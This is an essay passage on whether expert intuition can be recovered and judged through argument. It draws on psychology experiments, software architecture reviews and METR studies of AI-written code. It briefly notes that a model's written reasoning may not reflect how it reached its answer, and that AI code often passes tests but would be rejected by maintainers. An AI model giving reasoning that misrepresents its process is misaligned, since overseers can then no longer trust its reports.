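An interviewer might ask a nurse to recall a baby she worried about before anyone else did, and to tell the story from the beginning. They would then go over it again to get the order of events right. Wherever her view of the baby changed, they would ask what she saw or felt, what she had expected instead, what would have reassured her, and what a new nurse might have missed. After many such interviews, some cues come up repeatedly.

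Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study in which Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. The interviews produced a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so anyone who argued from adult patients would have misread them.

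This is good evidence for both sides. Before the interviews, a supervisor who counted only published signs of infection would have ignored knowledge that could save a baby's life. Afterwards, other people could state much of that knowledge. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme, which spread widely through the profession. But wide use doesn't show how much of the original nurses' skill trainees learn. The chick-sexing study is more convincing because it measured novices before and after instruction.

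The cues help in a debate only if the judge can follow them, no matter who recovers them. Kahneman and Klein mention that chess champions such as Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own, but that these weaker players could see the champion was right once someone led them through the position. Debate is supposed to work the same way, but the people following along in that example were very strong players, and the nurses' cues went to other nurses. Of these examples, only the chick-sexing sheet worked for complete outsiders.

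### What is still hard to recover

Expert judgment can be accurate, unstated and hard to recover at once, but this happens less often than the critics' argument suggests. Experts become accurate in fields where outcomes are clear and arrive quickly. Researchers can also most easily find out what experts are responding to in those fields, because they can test each suspected cue against the same outcomes. Chick sexers and neonatal nurses made accurate judgments that they couldn't explain until researchers studied them carefully. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters may also have hunches they can't explain, but there is little reason to think those hunches are accurate.

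The clearest exception in this research is the impression a radiologist gets from a half-second look at a mammogram. These impressions are more accurate than chance. Four careful experiments narrowed their source down to the fine texture of the tissue, but did not produce an instruction that a layperson could use. Because the impressions are weak and inconsistent, ignoring one radiologist's impression would usually do little harm. Ignoring them across a whole screening programme could do more, since many weak impressions might add up to something useful.

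Kahneman and Klein hold that it must be possible, at least in principle, to specify the cues behind a skilled intuition, even if the expert doesn't know them. That seems right for radiology, and Evans and colleagues hope that engineers will build the signal into software. But if the specification were a formula with thousands of terms describing the texture of an image, a lay judge would have to rely on the formula's track record, as they would with the radiologist's bad feeling.

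Much of what worries the critics lies in fields where nobody has an independent outcome to check the expert's judgment against. A blood test eventually shows whether the nurse was right about the baby, but no test shows whether a translation has caught the tone of a joke or whether a vase is delicate. Researchers who study experts in the field often ask other members of the profession who is best, which can't rule out a mistake the whole profession makes. Sibley's critics and Dai's translators may have the kind of knowledge that argument leaves out, but these methods can't show whether they do.

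Recovering tacit knowledge also takes time. The sheet about chicks took a minute to read, but Biederman had been looking at the pictures for almost two decades before he asked someone who knew where to look. A supervisor who has to approve work this week can't wait for research into the expert's intuition, so knowledge that is recoverable in principle may still be missing when the decision is made.

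## Whether giving reasons makes judgment worse

Asking an expert for her reasons is the obvious way to find out what she knows, but it might also change her verdict for the worse. Such a change is distortion. For example, the architect might talk herself into choosing the faster payment service because speed is easier to describe than structure.

Psychologists have tested whether giving reasons makes judgment worse by asking some people for reasons and others for none, then comparing their judgments. They have found harm in some experiments, no effect in others and a benefit in a few. The results seem to depend largely on when people give their reasons and whether they have the words for what they know.

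### Jams, courses and posters

The best-known experiment, reported in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), compared 49 college students' ratings of five strawberry jams with those of trained experts. The students tasted the jams, but before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). For the students who explained their taste in jam, the correlation was 0.11.

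Wilson and Schooler think giving reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A student might like a jam for a balance of flavours that she can't describe. When she has to explain her rating, she thinks of how lumpy the jam is, decides she dislikes lumps, and rates the jam lower.

In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose college courses, and the standard was how highly other students had rated those courses. Students who analysed their reasons chose worse courses by this standard, and so did students who rated every piece of information about every course. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) note in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* that rating everything did more damage than giving reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating everything makes the options look too similar, because every course has some good points and some bad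 ones.

That finding counts against rubrics, which also make people score one attribute after another. It seems to conflict with Kahneman's army interviews, where interviewers' final intuitive judgment worked well after they had scored six traits. But Kahneman picked traits he expected to matter, whereas the students rated everything they had read, so a short list of relevant criteria may be safer than a long one.

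In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, published in The MIT Press Reader, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks criticise the jam study. Students who had just praised a jam's fruitiness may have felt that they had to give it a matching rating, in case anyone checked. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they were describing flavours from memory. In an early version of the experiment, students who explained each jam straight after tasting it agreed with the experts more closely, though there were only five of these students.

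The pressure to be consistent is a weak objection to the result, since anyone who demands reasons creates the same pressure. The delay is a better objection, because a judge can usually look at the work again.

Another problem is using the experts' preferences as the standard, since somebody who likes a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter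 was out of the room.

In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had given reasons. When another experimenter phoned about 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, on a measure that included whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it.

Giving reasons seems to have misled the women because it was easier to say what was good about a funny cat than about Monet's water lilies. They wrote about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it, even though women in the control group almost never wanted one. Their ratings then closely matched what they had written, with a correlation of 0.93.

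This experiment largely avoids Newell and Shanks's objections, because the posters were in front of the women while they wrote and the experimenter threw the reasons away before collecting anonymous ratings. But the experiment was small. If the women who gave reasons had chosen as the control group did, about seven more of them would have taken a painting.

Wilson and colleagues believe that people later regretted their posters because the reasons behind the choice faded and their usual taste returned. If so, women who gave reasons but still chose a painting should have been as satisfied as the control group. They were somewhat less satisfied, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance.

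Thinking about reasons can also worsen judgments about facts. Thorsteinson and Withrow describe an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which people who thought about their reasons predicted the winners of college basketball games less accurately than people who relied on intuition. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, used tasks with objective measures of quality and found that thinking about reasons made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. If both effects are common, a supervisor can't learn much about a particular decision from the average effect of giving reasons.

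### Describing a face

Describing something can make people worse at recognising it, even when they don't have to justify a verdict. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup than those who listed US states and their capitals. Psychologists call this *verbal overshadowing*. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of how language affects perception, still cites the effect for both faces and colours.

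The usual explanation is that people recognise a face by how its features fit together but describe it one feature at a time. Someone who has just written "brown hair, thin nose" then searches the lineup for those features.

Later work confirmed the effect but found it smaller. In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), researchers at many laboratories repeated the experiment using methods they had committed to in advance. People who described the robber immediately after the video were 4% less likely to identify him than the control group, and those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16% less likely.

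So a supervisor who wants a description should probably ask for it while the expert is looking at the work, or very soon afterwards. Some risk would remain, because the women in the poster study could see the posters and still changed their minds.

### Experiments that found no harm

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, set up a task that should have favoured tacit judgment. In their first experiment, 144 people looked at pictures of bugs and estimated how poisonous each one was on a scale from 0 to 50. The bugs differed in their legs, antennae, wings and spots, and the right answer came from a formula that multiplied these features together. This made the rule hard to work out, and people did better if they compared each bug with similar ones they remembered.

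Participants made 250 practice judgments and saw the right answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 of them well enough for another person to reproduce the judgments. Hoffmann and colleagues expected that explaining would push people towards looking for rules and so make them less accurate.

They found no good evidence of either effect. When participants later judged new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 points for those who had explained their earlier judgments and 5.5 for those who had not. The results were more than five times as likely if the groups didn't differ than if they did. About half of each group judged by memory. In a second experiment, with 110 people, the formula just added up the features, so explaining should have helped, but it didn't. The main change was that people felt slightly less confident immediately after explaining a judgment.

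Unlike in the jam and poster studies, participants in these experiments explained their judgments after making them, and they couldn't predict which ones they would have to explain. The results are good evidence that occasionally having to explain a judgment doesn't make people worse at learning a task. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when people write down their reasons before deciding.

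Hoffmann and colleagues also graded how informative each person's explanations were. The grades barely correlated with accuracy (−0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second). If the same is true of experts, a supervisor can't tell who has good judgment from how well they explain it. That would be a problem for oversight by argument even if giving reasons never changed anyone's verdict.

Thorsteinson and Withrow did have some people give reasons before judging. They showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, one fact at a time. Some students then rated the apartments immediately. Others first spent four minutes thinking about the apartments, listing reasons for and against them, or doing an unrelated memory task. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. With fewer than 40 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.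 The students also learned everything about the apartments in words, so they had little tacit knowledge to lose.

The unrelated task was included to test the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis's bolder claim that people make better complex decisions when they stop thinking about them and let unconscious thought take over. In one of his team's studies, people read about four cars with ten attributes each. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought carefully about the choice, which is no better than guessing.

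Newell and Shanks report that many researchers, themselves included, couldn't replicate this finding. Another team ran an experiment with almost 400 people, varying the difficulty of the distraction, the time available and the complexity of the choice. About 60% of people chose the best option whatever they did. A meta-analysis also found that the supporting evidence came mainly from small studies.

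The original test also put deliberation at a disadvantage. People had to deliberate from memory about facts they had seen briefly, and the researchers sometimes gave cupholders the same weight as fuel economy. In a second experiment by Thorsteinson and Withrow, people who deliberated with a memory aid made better decisions than people who deliberated without one.

The failure of this theory weakens the popular idea that the mind weighs evidence better when left alone, though it doesn't refute the jam study, which compared giving reasons with only tasting and rating. A more recent study also favours deliberation. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks, along with forecasts from four experts and each expert's past accuracy. Those told to take their time chose better than those told to decide quickly and intuitively.

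Some theories predict that deliberation makes people apply rules step by step instead of forming an overall impression, but Forst and Glöckner found no sign of this. The same model of holistic judgment fitted most people in both groups. However, nobody had to state reasons, so the experiment tested thinking rather than explaining.

A meta-analysis by the psychologists Fox, Ericsson and Best found that people who think aloud, voicing the thoughts they are already having, do about as well as people who stay silent, although they take longer. Asking people to explain their thoughts does change how well they do, usually for the better. The manager could therefore record the architect thinking aloud as she compares the designs, with little risk to her verdict, though he would miss anything that never becomes a conscious thought.

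### A good palate and few words

The best clue to whose judgment is at risk comes from a study of wine drinkers. *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996) tested 107 people: 39 who rarely drank red wine, 43 who drank it regularly but had little or no formal training, and 25 who worked with wine or had taken several courses on it. Each person tasted a red wine, spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword, and then tried to pick out the same wine from four.

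Only the regular drinkers without training did significantly worse after describing the wine. Experts did about the same, and people who rarely drank wine did slightly better, though this may have been chance. Melcher and Schooler conclude that the regular drinkers had learned to taste differences they couldn't name, and that describing the wine made them rely on their poor vocabulary rather than their palate.

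Further analysis supports this. Among people who did the crossword, more frequent wine drinkers were better at recognising the wine, while among people who described the wine, those who scored higher on a short quiz about wine terms did better.

The harm disappeared when everyone repeated the exercise with a second wine. Researchers have seen the same thing with faces and music. Melcher and Schooler have no firm explanation, but they suggest that people may learn to switch between their words and their perceptions. If so, an architect who explains her decisions every week may do little harm to her judgment.

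Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, present a scheme from Dijkstra and colleagues that extends this idea to other kinds of judgment:

| | Can describe the subject well | Cannot describe it well |
|---|---|---|
| **Much practical experience** | Giving reasons has no effect | Giving reasons does harm |
| **Little practical experience** | Giving reasons helps | Giving reasons has no effect |

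The poster study roughly fits this scheme. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.6 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 in the control group. Among women who had taken more courses, the averages were 6.5 for those who gave reasons and 6.3 for the control group. But these groups were very small, and the difference between them was only marginally significant.

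An experienced architect with formal training belongs in the top left of the table, so asking her for reasons should do little harm. But people can explain some qualities better than others. She may be able to discuss security in detail yet struggle to describe what makes a design hard to change. On that question, she could be in the same position as the untrained wine drinkers.

The type of task probably matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues discuss experiments in which de Langhe and colleagues held people accountable either for their results or for how they reached their judgments (*process accountability*). Process accountability produced more accurate judgments when people had to weigh and add up several pieces of information, but it made no difference when they had to rely on remembered cases.

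Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that even this benefit is partly an illusion. Some studies found that people did no better with process accountability than with no accountability, so process accountability may only look helpful when compared with holding people responsible for results, which may make them do worse. Another team found some evidence of harm. In their experiments, filming people made them slower to learn categories that no simple rule describes, but didn't affect how they learned categories with a simple rule.

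Explaining choices can also make them more consistent over time. Leisti and Häkkinen asked students to choose between versions of a photograph that differed slightly in sharpness, graininess, colour or brightness, and counted how often someone preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. Explaining the choices didn't reduce these contradictions while the task was completely new. It did so later, by helping the students settle on how much each defect mattered to them.

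Formulas seem to have beaten the clinicians they imitated because the clinicians were inconsistent, so a habit of explaining might correct one of the main weaknesses of expert judgment. Consistent preferences can still be bad, though. The students also had an advantage, because blur and graininess are easy to name.

### Step-by-step reasoning in language models

Language models can also answer directly or write out their reasoning first, a technique called *chain of thought*. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested it on six tasks where psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people perform worse. On three of them, the models also usually did worse when they reasoned first.

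In one task, models saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. In another task, models had to find a particular person among five similar faces, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51% with reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, did slightly better on the strings when it reasoned first, and its accuracy on the faces fell only from 98% to 95%.

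The third task is the most relevant to argument. Models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it perfectly. GPT-4o learned all ten in about three rounds when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it needed more than twelve, apparently because it kept returning to the feature that was right 80% of the time. Schauer's point that legal reasons nearly always cover more cases than the decision at hand helps to explain this. A person or a model looking for a reason tends to look for something general, which is a mistake when the exceptions matter.

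Reasoning did no consistent harm on the other three tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting certain logical contradictions from 53% to 94%, and it helped several models choose the best of four apartments. Earlier research had found that deliberation made people worse at such choices. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to models having all the facts in front of them, while people had to remember them. But the finding about people came from Dijksterhuis's research on unconscious thought, and that effect has largely failed to replicate, so people and models may not differ on this task.

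These tests used models from 2024, and later findings are mixed. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that, across nine benchmarks that require inferring a pattern from examples, models scored about five percentage points higher when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. It left out models trained to reason at length because they couldn't answer directly.

Researchers who did test such models found both harm and benefit. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), longer reasoning lowered accuracy on some of the tasks designed to reveal failures, but the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence of significant harm in Qwen3 models. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt on some trick questions, where a model's first answer was sometimes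 right and further reasoning led it to abandon that answer.

The effect can differ between models on the same kind of task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving the individual characters in text. Reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3.6-27B in some conditions and made almost no difference to those of Gemma4-31B. According to *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), researchers have collected many examples of both harm and benefit but have no principled account of which tasks reasoning helps and which it harms.

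The effect of giving reasons on judgment seems to depend partly on how long the reasoning is. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then peaks and falls. But models also write more on questions that are difficult for them, so a link between long reasoning and wrong answers doesn't prove that the length caused the mistakes.

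Two studies looked at models acting as judges, which is closer to their role in oversight. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested model judges with and without the usual explanation of their verdicts. Most were less consistent without it, but on difficult comparisons a few of the best models held steady or improved slightly.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) concerns subjective preferences about writing, where tacit judgment should matter a lot. Models given only instructions agreed with the human preferences 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, and those built to reason did no better than the others. But the most accurate system, at 81.8% for English, was a specialised reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. So a model can state its reasons first and still judge writing fairly well, at least if it was trained to judge. However,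 a model's written reasoning isn't always how it reached its answer, so the reasons may have contributed little to its accuracy.

### Hearing someone else's reasons

Almost all the people in these experiments explained or described something themselves, but a debate judge listens to other people's reasons and can often give a verdict without writing any. The experiments therefore apply most directly to experts whom a debater asks to justify their opinions, judges who must write an explanation before deciding, and people who score work against a long rubric.

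There is some evidence that words supplied by someone else can affect recognition. Melcher and Schooler report that people recognise a smell better later if they hear its correct name when they first smell it, and worse if they hear a wrong name. A judge in a debate might hear both a more accurate and a less accurate word for the same thing, as when one debater calls a translation "restrained" and the other calls it "flat". The effect on the judge could depend on which word is more accurate and which debater is more persuasive.

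In another experiment they describe, by Fallshore and Schooler, people saw a face, described it in writing and then tried to recognise it. Other people tried to identify it using only the description. Describers who were good at recognising a face of a different race from their own also tended to write descriptions that worked for others, but there was no such link for faces of their own race. People are usually better at recognising faces of their own race, and whatever made some describers especially good at it didn't get into their descriptions. A debater who relies on an expert's description could lose the expert's advantage in the same way, even if writing the description doesn't harm the expert's own judgment.

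Debate could also distort the judge's verdict in the way Wilson and colleagues propose for the posters. If the merits of a funny cat photograph are easier to describe than those of a Monet, the debater for the photograph has more to say. A judge who would have preferred the Monet may then focus on captions and bright colours. The debater for the Monet can argue back, but its appeal is harder to put into words.

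This danger applies mainly to judges who can perceive the quality themselves. The manager has no feeling for software structure, so he has no good intuition for a debate to spoil, though it can still mislead him. An editor choosing between two translations of a poem has much more to lose. Judges like her also gain the most when a debater points out something they had missed, and skilled debaters might give her the vocabulary that seems to protect wine experts. These experiments don't show whether the harm or the benefit would be larger.

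An easy precaution is to ask for the verdict before the reasons. The architect could record her choice between the two designs, and her confidence in it, before anyone asks her to explain it. If she changes her mind while writing her reasons, the manager will have both verdicts. He won't know immediately which one to trust, but after enough decisions he can compare both sets of verdicts with what later changes cost.

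## What software architecture reviews catch and miss

Software companies supervised experts by argument long before anyone proposed doing it with AI. In an architecture review, an architect presents a design, reviewers ask how it will handle particular demands, and someone decides whether to go ahead. The reviewers usually know less about the design than the architect does, just as the judge in a debate knows less than the debaters. The company then has to maintain the software, so the cost of later changes can show whether the reviewers noticed what mattered.

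### Turning a complaint into a scenario

The best-known review method is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) set out for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The choice between the two payment services shows how it works.

The manager starts by presenting the *business drivers*, which are what the company needs from the system and why. This company needs to expand into four new countries without losing customers to slow payments. The architects then present the designs, and the reviewers identify the main idea behind each. In the faster design, nine components each keep a copy of the payment rules, so none has to wait for another. The slower design keeps the rules in one component and the code that handles outside payment providers in a second.

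Next, the group draws a *utility tree*. The root is the system's overall usefulness, and the main branches are qualities such as speed, security and ease of change. The group divides these into narrower concerns until each branch ends in a scenario that somebody can check. It then rates each scenario by how much it matters to the business and how hard it will be to achieve, and the reviewers use these ratings to decide where to start.

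"Painful to change" is too vague to be a scenario. A scenario needs a stimulus (an event), an environment (the circumstances) and a response (what should follow). The architect might suggest that if the company signs up a new payment provider while the service is running, two engineers who didn't write the service should have the provider working within ten person-days.

The reviewers then test each design against the scenario. If editing and testing one component takes a day and a half, the faster design needs 13.5 person-days and fails, while the slower design needs three and passes.

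The reviewers also classify the decisions behind these results. Where to keep the payment rules is a *sensitivity point*, because it strongly affects how easy the service is to change. It is also a *trade-off point*, because keeping the rules in one place makes every payment slower. A *risk* is a decision that may cause problems later, such as keeping nine copies of the rules with no way to check that they agree. A *non-risk* is a decision the reviewers have examined and consider safe.

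Finally, a wider group, which might include support staff and customers, suggests more scenarios and votes on them. The reviewers analyse those with the most votes in the same way and present their results.

*Experience with Performing Architecture Tradeoff Analysis*, by Kazman, Barbacci and colleagues, describes a method for finding where design decisions affect a quality such as speed or ease of change, so that people can study those decisions more closely. The paper uses a US Army battle management system as its example. The method looks for risks and trends rather than precise values, so a manager still has to choose between speed and ease of change, but the review identifies the design decision that involves this tradeoff.

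ATAM also depends on judgments that nobody explains. The figure of a day and a half per component, which would answer a leaf question in a debate, probably comes from an engineer's experience.

### What the scenario leaves out

The scenario makes part of the architect's complaint explicit, but it covers only one kind of change. She may be more worried about refunds, or about a change in tax law that nobody at the meeting thinks of. If a design passes the scenario, the manager may think he has dealt with her objection when he has dealt with only a small part of it.

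Multiplying nine components by a day and a half also leaves out the connections between them. Nine components form 36 pairs, compared with one pair for two components, and a change to one member of a pair may break the other. An experienced architect may sense that a design has too many of these connections without being able to say which will cause trouble.

Engineers who are afraid of breaking the payment service may stop suggesting improvements to it. The company then loses those improvements, and the loss doesn't appear in its records of how much work each change took.

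Reviewers could reduce these gaps by asking the architect about specific systems she has seen go wrong, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses. She might remember a project where adding a provider was easy but cancelling a half-finished payment took months, which would give the group a second scenario. However, designers who know the scenarios in advance can prepare for them, for example by making new providers easy to add while leaving the rest of the service hard to change.

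### Why design reasons get lost

Unlike ATAM, which begins with what people want from a system, *decision-centred reviews* begin with the choices its designers made. For each important decision, reviewers ask what the alternatives were, what counted for and against them, and whether the reasons still hold.

The two kinds of review should catch different mistakes. Suppose engineers copied the payment rules into nine components because the company's network was slow, but the company has since replaced the network. A decision-centred review would reveal that the original reason no longer applies. ATAM might miss this if the design still passed every scenario. Scenarios are better at exposing a well-reasoned decision that still leaves the company with a system that can't do what it needs.

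Both kinds of review are easier if the designers kept *decision records*, short notes, often a page or less, that describe the situation, the decision and its expected consequences. A record for the slower payment service might explain that the company expects to enter four countries, so it keeps the rules in one place and accepts slower payments. An engineer who wants to speed up the service two years later would then know what she might give up.

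Without a record, a newcomer to the team can see from the code what her predecessors chose but not what they rejected. They may not have written down their reasons because everyone on the team knew them at the time, an example of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Some of those people then leave, and what documents there are go out of date as the system changes.

Sometimes an architect has little reasoning to record. Tang and van Vliet warn that a decision can have a written rationale without being well reasoned. An architect could choose a design because it resembles one that worked before, then record whatever reasons sound respectable.

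In Babar and Gorton's 2009 survey, *Software Architecture Review*, practitioners reported that they mostly evaluated architectures informally and from experience. They rarely brought in reviewers from outside the project, although researchers strongly recommend it. Babar and Gorton based the 26 questions on earlier research and discussions with 20 experienced architects, according to PNNL, an American national laboratory. Babar and Gorton conclude that practitioners don't know enough about structured methods. That may be true, but the survey didn't test whether informal reviews lead to worse software.

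Researchers disagree about whether this reliance on experience is a weakness. Pretorius argues in *Beyond Reason* that both quick, holistic thinking and slower analysis have a place in architects' decisions. *Towards a Dual Processing Perspective of Software Architecture Decision Making* goes further and suggests that dismissing intuition may waste a chance to improve those decisions. But its evidence comes from psychology, management and product development, so it mainly makes a case for studying intuition in software. In *An Exploratory Study of Naturalistic Decision Making in Complex Software Architecture Environments*, Power and Wirfs-Brock (2019) apply ideas such as those from Klein's work on fire commanders to architects, and argue that different situations call for different ways of deciding. Tang, Razavian and Paech (2017) admit in *Human Aspects in Software Architecture Decision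 Making* that "we do not really know how to achieve sound decision making" in this field.

### Four companies build the same system

Testing whether experts can tell which design will be hard to change requires several systems that do the same job and a record of what later changes cost. The Simula Research Laboratory in Norway created these unusual conditions when it needed a web-based system to track its studies.

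Simula invited 81 companies to bid on a software system, received 35 bids and paid four companies to build it independently from the same specification. Two experts then assessed the results, as Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus describe in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*. One had 25 years of experience and spent up to 60 hours on the code, while the other had ten years and was paid for 16 hours. They worked separately and chose their own criteria.

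The first expert considered 11 characteristics, including sensible naming, simplicity and whether the design suited the system. Anda notes in *Assessment of Software System Evolvability* that software tools can't easily measure most of these, because many involve trade-offs that depend on the system's complexity and the developers' skills. So the experts could name their criteria, but someone without their training would have struggled to check whether a system met them.

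Researchers also ranked the systems using *code metrics*, such as the size of each part and how heavily the parts depend on one another. Later, Yamashita and Counsell (2012), in *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, used software to count *code smells*. These are patterns that often signal poor design, such as a single block of code that does far too much.

The test came when Simula replaced the platform that the four systems ran on. It hired six developers to adapt the systems, change how users logged in and add a new kind of report. Each developer worked on two systems, but took about half as long on the second because of what they had learned on the first. Yamashita and Counsell therefore used only each developer's first system, which left six observations.

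| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost | €25,370 | €51,860 | €18,020 | €61,070 |
| Lines of code | 7,937 | 14,549 | 7,208 | 8,293 |
| Rank from each expert (1 = easiest to maintain) | 1 and 1 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Rank from code metrics | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Code smells | 111 | 161 | 44 | 97 |
| Average hours of later work | 84 | 131 | 59 | 63 |
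| Defects introduced (weighted) | 15 | 21 | 9.5 | 10 |

The experts were right that D would be fairly easy to maintain and B hard. But both experts ranked A first, when it came third, and they thought poorly of C, which needed the least work. When Yamashita and Counsell sorted the four systems into high, medium and low maintainability, the experts' judgments and the metrics each gave the right category for two. The number of code smells gave the right category for three and the right order for all four.

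This is weak evidence against the experts. A random ordering of four systems has a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right, and the researchers tried several measures. The two developers who worked on A took 57 and 110 hours. If the study had included only the faster one, A would have needed the least work of the four systems, as the experts predicted, although that developer also introduced more defects than the slower one.

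The experts' written comments were also better than their rankings. The experts wrote that small changes to C might be easy but that a major extension wasn't realistic. The developers made only small and medium-sized changes, and they found C messy but easy to learn. A ranking from 1 to 4 couldn't express that condition, so the holistic verdict lost information that the experts had already put into words. A scenario specifying the size of the change would have kept it.

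The results don't favour sophisticated measurement either. Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012), in *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, compared several measures of the same four systems and found that they contradicted one another. Only system size and low *cohesion* (grouping code that doesn't belong together) were strongly associated with more maintenance work. They also warn that fixing the worst parts of the code may create more problems for the system as a whole. That gives some support to judging whole designs, but for these tasks a manager who counted lines of code would have done at least as well as the experts.

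### How long will the change take?

The payment scenario works only if somebody can estimate how much work a change needs. Anda reports, drawing on Magne Jørgensen's research, that experts' estimates of software development effort are mostly more accurate than estimates calculated from a system's attributes. Combining the two usually gives the best results.

This is the opposite of what Meehl found with clinicians. The likely reasons, according to Anda, are that researchers haven't established which variables matter most and have little data for calibrating their formulas.

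The experts do better than a formula, but their estimates are still often inaccurate. According to Shape of Code's *Employment in the software business*, a post by a researcher who analyses software data, only about 30% of estimates are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. Developers don't get better at estimating with practice. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experience helps only when people can learn from feedback.

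The architect's comparison could be right despite errors of this size. She estimated 13.5 days for one design and three for the other. If both estimates are within a factor of two, the first design takes at least 6.75 days and the second at most six, so she has them in the right order. Individual developers also tend to err consistently in one direction, so a single architect's comparison of two designs is more trustworthy than her claim that either will meet a ten-day limit.

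### When code passes its tests

Companies now need these judgments for code that AI agents write. Automated tests check this code quickly, but a program can pass every test and still be hard to read or extend. METR, which evaluates AI models, has compared tests with human review in two studies.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 pull requests (proposed code changes) and judged that none could be added to the project without more work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task.

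What METR called holistic evaluation turned up many faults that the tests had missed, but most of them could have gone on a checklist. All four pull requests that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems such as bad formatting. Two had other weaknesses, such as brittle or hard-to-maintain code, which are closest to the architect's complaint.

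The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used reviewers with a better claim to expertise. Four active maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they weren't told whether a person or an AI had written the code.

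The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human changes. METR counted this rate as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

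The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if tests decided what counted as success, but only half of those that take about eight minutes if maintainers decided. These estimates are less reliable than the main result because the benchmark has few long tasks.

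The maintainers did give reasons. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so models can get better at this. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and current models may do better.

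The 68% figure is also a reason to be cautious about the maintainers' judgment, because it means they turned down about a third of the code that their own projects had accepted. Standards may have risen since then, but maintainers also seem to disagree about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready.

Maintainers often reject changes without giving a reason. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI work. The maintainers closed most of these changes without comment, and sometimes the only reason they gave was that the code looked AI-generated. An outsider can't tell whether these rejections reflect experience or prejudice against AI.

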